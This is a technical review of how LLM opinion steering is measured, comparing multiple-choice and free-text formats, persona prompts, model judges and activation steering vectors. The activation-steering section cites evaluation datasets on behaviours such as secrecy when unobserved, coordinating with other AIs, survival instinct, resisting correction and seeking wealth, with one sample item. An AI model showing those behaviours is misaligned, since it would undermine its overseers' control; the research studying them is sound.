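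The analysis covers only models whose output the researchers could convert into percentages. This excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for both Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. It excluded Claude 3 Haiku only for Harris, where the model often replied that it would not speculate about exit polls. All nine remaining configurations overestimated Harris's favorability, with a median prediction of about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the poll average.

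Parikh and colleagues point out that the models they could analyze may be the ones most willing to make confident forecasts. They also found that models disagreed more about Harris than about Trump, but the exclusions left a different set of models for each candidate. Comparing only the models that answered for both candidates would make the two sets the same. In a steering study, the same problem can arise within one model if a persona gets it to answer questions it otherwise refuses.

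### Should researchers force an answer?

One reason to force answers is to make them easier to compare. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed options of the Political Compass Test capture less than an open answer would, but defends them as a consistent basis for comparing models on a large scale. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point agreement scale for similar reasons. It also collects free text, because the scale may encourage agreement and free text is closer to how people use chatbots.

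Forced choice makes particular sense when simulating survey respondents, because people rarely refuse to answer. In the human surveys run by Weeber and colleagues, at most 0.8 percent of responses were invalid. A simulated sample that refused 60 percent of the questions would not resemble those respondents, even if its other answers matched theirs.

Forcing an answer might also reveal leanings that training has masked. Weeber and colleagues found evidence of such biases. Instruction-tuned models rated marginalized groups more favorably when the descriptions stated their race or gender, yet negative biases toward those groups persisted in less explicit tasks. But the rating task already required an answer on a fixed scale, and the bias appeared only when the task changed. These results support using several kinds of tasks more than they support forcing an answer to a direct question.

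The main objection to forced choice is that it may produce answers users never see. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure can't justify conclusions about its values. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a chat model wrote balanced text for all 84 open-ended political prompts, and the paper suggests that the left-wing lean found in earlier studies may be an artifact of forced choice. The objection is weaker if users press for answers themselves. DeepSeek usually showed no position on Catalan independence when first asked, but nearly always showed one when asked again.

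Researchers also disagree about whether forced choice inflates or shrinks a model's leanings, but two findings cited as opposites in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), don't really conflict. In the census experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, forced answers approached an even split after corrections for order and labels. *GYROval* treats this as shrinkage, although the experiments didn't compare forced with unforced answers. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, cultural alignment became stronger without fixed options. *GYROval* treats this as evidence that forced choice inflates leanings, but it means that forced choice had weakened the alignment.

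The balanced texts in *The Neutral Mask* are better evidence that forced choice inflates leanings, since it would have produced a measurable lean where the texts show none. Didenko and colleagues mention a similar spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favored neither side. But *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that seven models' own leanings for or against China mostly persisted when the format changed. When the models could reason before answering, six of the seven leaned the same way as in the forced test, and the seventh was close to neutral in both. Reasoning made the lean stronger in two models.

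Although they were free to reason, those seven models still ended at least 97 percent of their replies by choosing "(A)" or "(B)", whereas the model in *The Neutral Mask* took no side. So forced choice can exaggerate a leaning compared with neutral replies, and understate it compared with replies in which the model reasons before choosing.

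## Does steering carry over from multiple choice to free text?

Most of the studies that compared forced with unforced answers didn't steer their models. A steering study also needs to test whether a prompt that changes a model's choices on a survey changes its *free-text answers*, which it writes in its own words with no options shown. This requires coding the answers into positions, which adds errors of its own.

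### Personas with unusual combinations of views

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, used persona prompts on seven chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, none of which is still current. Each persona combined a demographic group with a stance, such as a political liberal who wants a much larger military. The 60 stances came from the Pew surveys in OpinionQA, with 20 each on politics, race and gender. The researchers looked for stances on which liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, or women and men differ most. They dropped any stance that fewer than 5 percent of a group held, to avoid contradictory or extremely rare personas.

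They call a persona *congruous* if belonging to its group makes its stance more likely, and *incongruous* if it makes the stance less likely. Incongruous people are common. In Pew's data, 44.5 percent of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

For each persona, the models wrote 50 statements that such a person would agree with but others wouldn't. GPT-4 then read each statement alongside the stance and its opposite, and chose which of the two the statement was more likely to support. Steerability was the percentage of statements that matched the persona's stance. These are the averages over the seven models:

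| Topic | Stance only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The paper's headline result of 9.7 percent is the average gap, in percentage points, between congruous and incongruous personas. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100 to 83.5 percent on politics but had almost no gap on race or gender. Its statements were also by far the most alike, so it was highly steerable but gave a narrow picture of each persona, which a multiple-choice test couldn't have revealed.

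Steerability here means arguing for an opinion stated in the prompt, whereas in OpinionQA the prompt says only "Democrat" and the model has to infer what Democrats think about guns. Even with the opinion stated, the models sometimes wrote in support of the group's usual opinion instead.

### What the 51.5 percent figure means

Liu, Diab and Fried also tested whether a multiple-choice survey could have predicted their free-text results. They gave the models the original Pew questions without a persona and used first-token probabilities to find which of two opposing stances each model favored. The favored stance was also the one the model was easier to steer toward in free text 51.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all models and stances, the multiple-choice probabilities explained only 1.8 percent of the variation in steerability.

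The experiment didn't test whether steering works differently in the two formats, because it steered the models only in free text. The comparison therefore changes the format and adds steering at the same time. Suppose a model prefers smaller government in the survey and would also argue for it in an unsteered essay. Suppose also that it supports smaller government in 96 percent of its statements when told to, and larger government in 98 percent when told to do that instead. This counts as a mismatch, even though the two formats agree about the model's opinion and steering works almost perfectly in both directions.

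Noise also pushes the match rate toward 50 percent. When a model scores close to 100 percent in both directions, one or two statements decide which direction counts as easier. The multiple-choice measurement is unreliable too, since one of the seven models was Llama 2 7B, whose first-token and written answers often differed in tests by Wang and colleagues. The sample is also fairly small. Sixty stances make about 30 opposing pairs, so seven models give roughly 210 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

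In these models, survey answers were almost no help in predicting how well a model would write as a conservative. The figure is evidence against the common assumption that a model which leans left in a survey will be worse at this.

### The same political signal in both formats

*Framing the Narrative* comes closer to a direct test, because it gave ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the same kind of political signal in both formats. In this part of the study, the signal came from question wording that leaned toward one side, rather than from a persona. Some pairs of questions differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other pairs had opposing premises, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers wages. Three model judges scored the free-text answers on the same five-point scale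 as the multiple-choice answers, and the median was the final score.

Every model moved toward the side that the wording implied, in both formats and with both kinds of wording, but the size of the movement was much less consistent. The table shows the difference in points between the two wordings for six of the models.

| Model | Terms: multiple choice | Terms: free text | Premises: multiple choice | Premises: free text |
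|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

The correlation between multiple-choice and free-text effects, calculated from the published results for all ten models, is about 0.76 for terms and about −0.59 for premises. The models that premises moved most in multiple choice thus tended to move least in free text. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

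The likely reason is that the two premise tasks require different responses. In multiple choice, the model rates its agreement with a claim, such as that immigration depresses wages. In free text, it answers a question that assumes the claim is true, such as how immigration depresses wages. A model can reject the claim in the first task and still explain it in the second. The questions about terms stay nearly the same when the answer options are removed, and on those questions the models rank in roughly the same order in both formats.

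Individual answers agreed only moderately between the two formats. In the seven open-weight models, matched scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale 70.6 percent of the time. Judge errors account for some of the disagreement. In a sample of 200 answers, the judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with the human consensus. Dividing 0.58 by 0.85, a standard correction that treats the human consensus as the truth, gives 0.68, so judge errors probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

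The study also tested descriptions of the user, but only in multiple choice. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put demographic details into the prompt and collected both closed and open answers. They gave six models the Political Compass Test in 420 prompt variations. The demographic details significantly changed the results, which also differed between closed and open answers.

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) compared persona-prompted models across surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations. The models kept to their personas more consistently in more structured tasks. A survey may therefore overstate how consistently a model keeps to its persona in a chat, although a task with fewer possible answers also allows less inconsistency.

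### Steering against one-sided training

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes the most direct comparison by steering the same models toward the same values on the same questions, with and without answer options. Each question describes an everyday decision with two possible actions that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension. For example, one asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects attitudes to uncertainty.

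The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 using only multiple-choice questions. Each training run pushed a model toward one end of one of six dimensions, which made 12 runs per model. They then tried to steer the models toward each end with a prompt that described that end as a principle and told the model to follow it.

The multiple-choice measure averaged first-token probabilities over both option orders. A question counted as steerable only if the model preferred the action each of the two instructions called for. In free text, the model judge GPT-5.6 Luna rated each answer from 1 to 7. On the adjusted scale, 7 means the answer fully follows the instruction, 4 means it is balanced, and scores below 4 mean it favors the opposite value.

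Here are the results for Llama 3.1 on questions it hadn't seen in training.

| Training updates | Multiple choice: steerable questions | Free text: steered toward the trained value | Free text: steered toward the opposite value | Minimum share of those opposite-value answers that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 | 6.28 | 76% |
| 48 | 27% | 6.53 | 5.94 | 65% |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | – | 4.89 | 30% |
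| End of training | 0.9% | 6.59 | 5.12 | 37% |

Steerability in multiple choice collapses almost at once, while free-text steerability declines later and much less. But the published scores aren't on the same scale. The multiple-choice score counts the questions that pass a strict test, while the free-text score is an average rating and might fall more slowly just because it is an average.

The last column, which isn't in the paper, makes them easier to compare. If a share $s$ of the answers leans toward the requested value, the average rating is highest when all of those answers score 7 and all the others score 4:

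$$\text{mean}\le 7s+4(1-s)=4+3s$$

An average of 4.89 therefore requires $s$ to be at least 0.30. After 1,314 updates, the model chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. Yet in free text, at least 30 percent of its valid answers favored the opposite value when it was prompted to favor that value. The two formats therefore give different results for which side the model takes, and the difference in scales can't explain that. The calculation relies on the judge's ratings being right.

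First-token probabilities don't seem to explain the gap either. Training left almost no probability on the answer letters in some runs, but steerability was still at most 0.9 percent in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80 percent of the probability.

These results don't show that free text is generally easier to steer. The damage may be greatest on multiple-choice questions because Dierking and colleagues trained the models on them. A model trained on one-sided essays might show the opposite pattern.

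Which training setting appears more harmful can also depend on the answer format. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 learned from a reward model instead of from fixed answers, and a parameter $\beta$ set how much weight the reward had relative to staying close to the original model. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with a larger $\beta$. In free text, a weak setting ended with one of the lowest scores (4.31 at $\beta=10$), while the strongest setting did better (5.38 at $\beta=1000$). Neither measurement is reliable here, because at $\beta=10$ the model put only 13 percent of its probability on the answer letters, and in both settings the judge rejected about a third of the free-text answers as malformed.

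Some effects of the training clearly carry over. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions moved unsteered free-text answers toward the trained value, from 4.00 to 6.09. The researchers then trained the damaged models, again in multiple choice, to recognize which action matched which value. This raised multiple-choice steerability to 95 percent and free-text steerability to 6.63, slightly above where it started. The free-text figure covers only valid answers, which made up 87 percent of the total on average but only 21 percent in one run.

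The team also repeated the fine-tuning on Pew questions, where steerability on political items fell from 46 to 31 percent, but these results cover only multiple choice. It is still unknown whether steerability on real opinion questions would fall less in free text.

### Errors made by model judges

All of these free-text results depend on a model judge. Liu, Diab and Fried checked GPT-4 against crowdworkers on 1,200 statements and found an F1 score of 96.3 percent. F1 combines the share of the judge's target-stance labels that are correct with the share of target-stance statements that the judge finds.

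The F1 score is high partly because most of the statements expressed the target stance. If 85 percent of them do, a judge that always picks the target stance gets an F1 score of about 92 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is more informative. It was a good 0.81 overall, but only 0.43 for the stance in favor of larger government. The check also left out two of the seven models and all statements marked as ambiguous, so the full set was probably harder to judge.

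Many of the errors involved statements that were only loosely related to the stance. For example, the model wrote that students should be free to choose the school that suits them best, and GPT-4 took this as support for attending local schools over racially mixed ones. The human annotators pointed out that most students already attend local schools, so the statement seems to favor leaving the local community. Arguably it supports neither stance, but the judge had only two categories to choose from, which brings back the forced choice that free text was supposed to remove.

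Judge errors usually make a steering effect look smaller. Let $a$ be the share of replies in favor of the target that the judge codes correctly, and $b$ the share of all other replies that it codes correctly. If steering changes the true share in favor by $\Delta$, the measured change is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(a+b-1)\,\Delta$$

With a judge that is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, a true effect of 40 points appears as 32.

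This assumes that the judge is equally accurate with and without steering, which may not be true. Suppose a persona makes a model express its opinions more bluntly without changing them, and half of its replies favor the target both before and after steering. Before steering, the judge misses 30 percent of the favorable replies because they are vague, so it measures 35 percent in favor. After steering, it codes every reply correctly and measures 50 percent, a 15-point increase caused entirely by the change in the judge's accuracy.

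The persona can also show up in the text. Liu, Diab and Fried note that models often begin with phrases like "As a politically conservative individual". A judge that associates conservatives with certain opinions could be influenced by this. For incongruous personas, this would bias the judge's ratings toward the stereotype, so some of the 9.7-point gap could come from the judge instead of the model. An easy way to check would be to remove these openings before the judge reads the statements.

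Using several judges shows which results depend on the choice of judge. In *Framing the Narrative*, each judge found an effect in the expected direction for every model and both kinds of wording. Counts that depend on a cutoff varied much more between judges. For the open-weight models, the share of free-text answers that switched sides when the terms changed was 7.8 percent with one judge and 20.5 percent with another.

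The judges also agreed less often on answers from the closed models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Two judges put the same answer on the same side, or both called it neutral, 40 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 78 percent for the open-weight models. The comparison with human annotators covered only the open-weight models, so it doesn't show how accurate the judges are on the closed ones.

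### Studies that find more agreement

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to test models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They found that the models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question.

This is compatible with the 51.5 percent figure because the two studies measure different things. Moore and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer in both formats, while Liu, Diab and Fried tested whether its unsteered answer predicts which way it is easier to steer. The model that prefers smaller government in both formats would count as consistent in the first study but as a mismatch in the second.

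Moore and colleagues found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. Steering studies usually use the questions that divide people most, so an average over all 300 topics probably overstates how consistent models will be on those questions.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found that cultural alignment is stronger without fixed options. This concerns a third quantity, the distance between a model's answers and human ones. Removing the options can change that distance only by changing the answers, so the result is evidence that answers differ between formats, but not that free text makes models easier to steer. Answers that vary more can score better against a divided population even if their average position stays the same, as the comparisons with a uniform guess showed.

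### Which format should be the standard?

The main argument for free text is that it resembles how people use chatbots. In the experiment with Llama 3.1, the multiple-choice results alone would have led a researcher to conclude that prompts could no longer get the model to express the opposite value, but they often still could when the request was for advice in ordinary language.

But free-text tasks differ from one another as much as some of them differ from multiple choice. Liu, Diab and Fried asked for statements that other people would reject, which encourages one-sided replies. *Framing the Narrative* asked for at most 50 words and avoided asking for the model's opinion, and Dierking and colleagues asked what to do in a particular situation. If a model hedges or drifts to a neighboring topic, as in the statement about schools, the score depends heavily on the coding rules.

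Multiple choice has an advantage when the target is a human population, because survey respondents like Pew's also picked from a list of options. Nobody knows how a model judge would have coded their answers if they had written a paragraph instead, so a comparison between coded paragraphs and survey answers includes an unknown amount of coding error. This also affects Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison of free-text answers with Pew data.

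No single format can be the standard for every study, because the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to describe a model or simulate people. A general claim that a model is steerable requires testing both formats with the same steering prompt, questions and rule for success. Dierking and colleagues come closest to doing this, but they score the two formats by different rules. They could apply the same rule without collecting new answers, by counting a question as steerable in free text only if the judge puts the model on the requested side under both instructions.

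## What happens when steering acts on a model's activations?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it answers, without changing its prompt or parameters. Researchers usually add a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers meant to push the model toward a behavior or opinion. They often build this vector from multiple-choice questions, so the answer format can affect the steering as well as the measurement.

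### How a steering vector is made

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method introduced by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, needs questions with two options, only one of which shows the target behavior. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the belief that no humans are watching. The model reads "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved" and is asked whether it would say this. The options are "(A): No" and "(B): Yes", and the desired answer is B.

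The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Add the letter of the desired answer to the end of the question, run the model, and record the activations at that letter in one layer of the network.
2. Do the same with the other letter.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the result over all $N$ questions.

In symbols, with $a(x,y)$ for the activations when letter $y$ follows question $x$,

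$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{+})-a(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

To steer, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the activations at the same layer while the model answers a new question. A larger positive $\lambda$ pushes the model more strongly toward the behavior, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it away.

Recording the activations at the answer letters risks mixing a preference for one letter into the steering vector. Suppose each difference has a part $u$ that reflects the behavior and a part $\ell$ that reflects "A" rather than "B". A question whose desired answer is A contributes $u+\ell$, and one whose desired answer is B contributes $u-\ell$. If the desired answers are split evenly, $\ell$ cancels. If A is the desired answer 90 percent of the time, the average is $u+0.8\,\ell$, and the vector will push the model toward the letter "A" along with the behavior.

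Tan and colleagues therefore randomized which letter marked the desired answer, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The letters still affected how well the steering worked.

### Steering that moves answers the wrong way

They built vectors for 40 datasets and two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each test question, they subtracted the logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) of the undesired answer from that of the desired answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, from $\lambda=-1.5$ to $\lambda=1.5$, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is their measure of steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the desired answer.

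On several datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

A vector can move the logit difference in the wrong direction without changing the answer. If the difference falls from 4 to 3, the probability of the desired answer only drops from 98 to 95 percent. But Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found larger losses when they looked separately at questions on which unsteered Llama 2 7B already favored the desired answer. Steering toward that answer lowered its average probability on all seven of their datasets, by between 7 and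 53 percentage points. Almost any disturbance will lower probabilities that start out high, but the result still means that a vector can undo a model's existing agreement.

### A label bias in the steering effect

Tan and colleagues found that the option labels often explained much of the variation in how well steering worked from question to question. A vector might work well when the desired answer was "B" but work poorly, or push the model the opposite way, when it was "A". They call this *steerability bias*. It differs from ordinary label bias, which is present before any steering.

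A simple model shows the difference. Let $m$ be the logit difference in favor of the desired answer:

$$m(\lambda)=m_0\pm b+(\beta\pm c)\,\lambda$$

The signs are plus when the desired answer is A and minus when it is B. Ordinary label bias, $b$, changes where the line starts. Steerability bias, $c$, changes the slope, and $\beta$ is the part of the steering effect that doesn't depend on the letter. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.8, the slope is 1.3 when the desired answer is A and −0.3 when it is B. The vector then works on average but fails on every question where the desired answer is B. This would produce two clusters of questions, one with negative slopes, a pattern Tan and colleagues saw in some of their least steerable datasets. In other datasets, the labels explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

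The favored letter also changed with the dataset. Steering worked better toward "B" on questions about whether the model would accept a change to its goals, but better toward "A" on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. "Yes" was generally easier to steer toward than "No", though not in every dataset. A correction for this bias estimated on one topic could therefore make the bias worse on another.

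Correcting for the unsteered model's preference for a letter removes $b$ but not $c$. If the letter and the behavior simply add up in the activations, as in the sum above, balancing the letters when building the vector should remove $c$. The bias remained, so they apparently don't simply add up, but Tan and colleagues didn't establish why.

Balancing is more useful in the measurement. Averaging the logit differences from both orders, as for an ordinary order effect, cancels $+c$ and $-c$ and leaves a slope of $\beta$. This gives a fair estimate of the average effect but doesn't improve the vector, so using it on a question in a single order still gives a slope of $\beta+c$ or $\beta-c$.

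Another possible fix is to avoid reading the activations at the letters. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of building a vector. In some, they used a prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior and recorded the activations just before the model answered, with no letter added. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but with each one, many questions still moved the wrong way. Vectors built from the same questions often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). They didn't report slopes by letter, so the steerability bias may have shrunk without improving the overall result. A better predictor of success was whether the individual activation differences in a dataset pointed the same way before averaging.

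### Does the effect reappear in free text?

Tan and colleagues tested only multiple choice, and justified this by citing Rimsky and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice results generally correlate with free-text ones. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes Rimsky and colleagues' work as reporting limited transfer to free text. Both descriptions can be right, since small effects in free text can still correlate with large ones in multiple choice.

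Im and Li compared four ways of computing a vector, including the average difference described above. That method did best on all seven datasets in multiple choice. In free text, it did best on four and second best on the other three. They conclude that their findings carry over to free text. But they built new vectors from free-text answers for the free-text test, so the results show that a method that works well in one format often works well in the other. They don't show that a vector made from multiple-choice questions works in free text.

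The sizes of the effects also match poorly. The table shows the results for the average-difference vectors. The free-text column gives the gap in GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, between text steered toward the behavior and text steered away from it.

| Behavior | Multiple choice: chosen when steered away | Multiple choice: chosen when steered toward | Free text: gap in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
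| Coordinating with other AIs | 10% | 74% | 0.22 |
| Accepting correction | 16% | 90% | 2.28 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 24% | 64% | 2.66 |
| Refusing requests | 20% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 12% | 80% | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 18% | 64% | 0.89 |
| Seeking wealth | 28% | 62% | 0.44 |

The rank correlation between the multiple-choice and free-text gaps, calculated from these numbers, is about −0.07. This figure is rough because it covers only seven behaviors. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because Im and Li picked the best strength for each dataset, up to 3, in multiple choice but used a strength of 1 in free text. Still, the 70-point effect on refusals in multiple choice would have poorly predicted the 0.40-point effect in free text.

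Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a sharper contrast between forced choice and free text, using vectors unrelated to answer letters. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score. When the model had to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best, steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices between introverted and extraverted statements. The same vectors seemed to change its free text very little.

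Frising and Balcells read the free-text answers without scoring them, so they could have missed small effects. Some of their prompts, such as one that asks for the primary colors, also gave the model little opportunity to express personality. They suggest that the situation in the prompt may override the steering vector. This happened in the forced choice too, where adding a description of an extraverted character made the steering effect disappear.

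### The same vectors in both formats

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tests more directly whether steering transfers from multiple-choice questions to free text. He built steering vectors from contrasting answers for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. He chose the layer and strength using multiple-choice questions, allowing a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three tests of general ability, and then applied the same vectors to free text without adjusting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not told how the model had been steered, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the target behavior.

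| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusing requests | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when Raj steered toward it and fell when he steered against it. Steering against refusals reduced them, but steering toward them didn't produce more. Hallucination rose whichever way he steered. On TruthfulQA, a separate test that he ran with two options per question, the hallucination vectors moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, so the rise wasn't because the vectors were useless outside the questions used to create them.

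One possible explanation is that steering made the models' writing less accurate in general. Their accuracy on a set of math problems fell by about 10 points on average, and a less capable model may make up more facts whatever the direction of the vector. Hundia and colleagues point out that strong steering often produces garbled text, which a model judge can mistake for hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings. He excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because at least one answer never ended, and in five of those sets this happened when he steered toward hallucination.

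This kind of steering can change free text, however. Hundia and colleagues built vectors from the models' own free-text answers, written under instructions to show a behavior or its opposite. At the best layer and strength, the hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.26 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 0.86 in Qwen3.5 9B. They left out settings that produced too much garbled text.

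Part of the failure in Raj's test may therefore come from using a multiple-choice vector on a free-text task. The studies also differ in that Hundia and colleagues allowed much stronger steering, put no limit on the loss of general ability, and steered only toward each behavior. Even within free text, the results depended on how they built the vector. For survival instinct in Qwen3.5, a vector averaged over the whole answer raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45, but one taken just before the answer began raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

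### What this implies for opinions

Most of these tests concern behaviors and personality traits. Some of Tan and colleagues' datasets come closest to testing opinions, covering being politically liberal, wanting abortion to be illegal, and following various religions, but a language model wrote those questions. None of the six studies compared a steered model's answers with those of a human group, so they measure steerability but not opinion alignment.

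The label problem should still apply to opinions, because it comes from how researchers build and test the vector, not from the topic. The tendency toward "Yes" is especially concerning because many surveys ask whether people agree with a statement. Suppose a vector for liberal views also pushes toward "Yes", with the same $\beta=0.5$ and $c=0.8$ as before. If the liberal answer is "Yes" on 80 percent of the questions, the average slope is 0.98. If it is "Yes" on only 20 percent, the average slope is 0.02, and the same vector seems to have no effect.

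Answers that shift in the wrong direction also matter more for opinion alignment than for an average behavior score. A steering vector can make a model more liberal on average while moving it away from liberals' answers on a third of the questions. Alignment scores like OpinionQA's compare the model with the group on each question separately, so gains on the other questions don't cancel those errors.

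The evidence is weakest on whether an opinion vector made from multiple-choice questions would work in free text. Sycophancy is the most relevant behavior because it affects which opinions a model expresses to a particular user, and its steering effect did transfer to free text. But Raj's sycophancy prompts covered both politics and language-technology research, and the shift was smaller and less certain on the political ones. Even in multiple choice, steering Llama 2 away from sycophancy with vectors built from the research questions raised the probability of the desired answers by less than 1 percentage point on the political questions, compared with 13 points on the research questions.

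## How far do published scores survive a change of format?

Raj's sycophancy vectors moved answers in the intended direction in both multiple choice and free text, but that doesn't make the size of the shift comparable. A published score can survive a change of format in one respect and fail in another, so four properties need separate tests:

- Direction: whether steering moves answers toward the target.
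- Ranking: which models, groups or steering methods score higher than others.
- Size: how far steering moves the answers.
- Absolute fit: how close the answers come to those of a human group.

Suppose steering moves one model by 20 points and another by 10 in multiple choice, and each moves half as far in free text. The direction of the shifts and the ranking of the models stay the same, but the shifts are smaller. If free text also makes both models more agreeable, whether or not they are steered, their fit to the human answers changes too.

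### When does the artifact cancel?

Researchers often hope that a format artifact will cancel if they compare steered with unsteered answers in the same format. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be a model's average answers before and after steering, on a scale from 0 to 1, without any artifact. If the format adds $a_0$ before steering and $a_1$ after it, the measured change is

$$(x_1+a_1)-(x_0+a_0)=(x_1-x_0)+(a_1-a_0)$$

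The artifact cancels only if $a_1=a_0$. A strong position bias or a change in how often the model refuses can break this condition.

Even a constant artifact of the answer format doesn't cancel out of an alignment score, because the score measures distance from a target. Here the human average is 0.50, and steering always moves the model by 0.15.

| Constant artifact | Before steering | After steering | Distance before | Distance after | Gain in alignment |
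|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the artifact happens to put the unsteered model exactly on the human average, so steering appears to make the match worse. Real alignment scores compare whole distributions instead of averages, but they have the same problem. OpinionQA's steerability score doesn't subtract the unsteered alignment, so the artifact can't cancel out.

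Comparing two models requires assuming that the format affects both equally. This is a strong assumption, because the biases described so far vary between models in size and sometimes in direction.

### Format effects larger than cultural differences

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind claims that a model is aligned with a culture: that the result is stable across formats, that alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others, and that prompts can steer a model toward a culture. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, none of which is still current.

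In the main stability test, unsteered models answered 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales. The researchers reversed the answer texts while leaving the numbers 1 to 4 in place, and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. They compared the resulting shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's answers changed significantly, and the average shift often exceeded 0.114. On a four-point scale, a shift of that size is equivalent to about a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction.

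The true shifts may be even larger. The published formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers before subtracting, which halves the difference when the shares are equal. But the researchers also describe the measure as a plain difference between averages, so it isn't clear which one they plotted.

A shift this large can change which country an unsteered model seems to resemble, so scores for absolute fit don't carry over to a new format. The test doesn't show whether steering effects do. If changing the format shifts the answers equally whether the prompt names Japan or Nigeria, the measured difference between the two personas stays the same.

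Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences the models don't state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs of letters. The table shows how much the ratings depended on the setup across six cultural dimensions.

| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with a significant effect |
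|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 | 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| With or without reasoning | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

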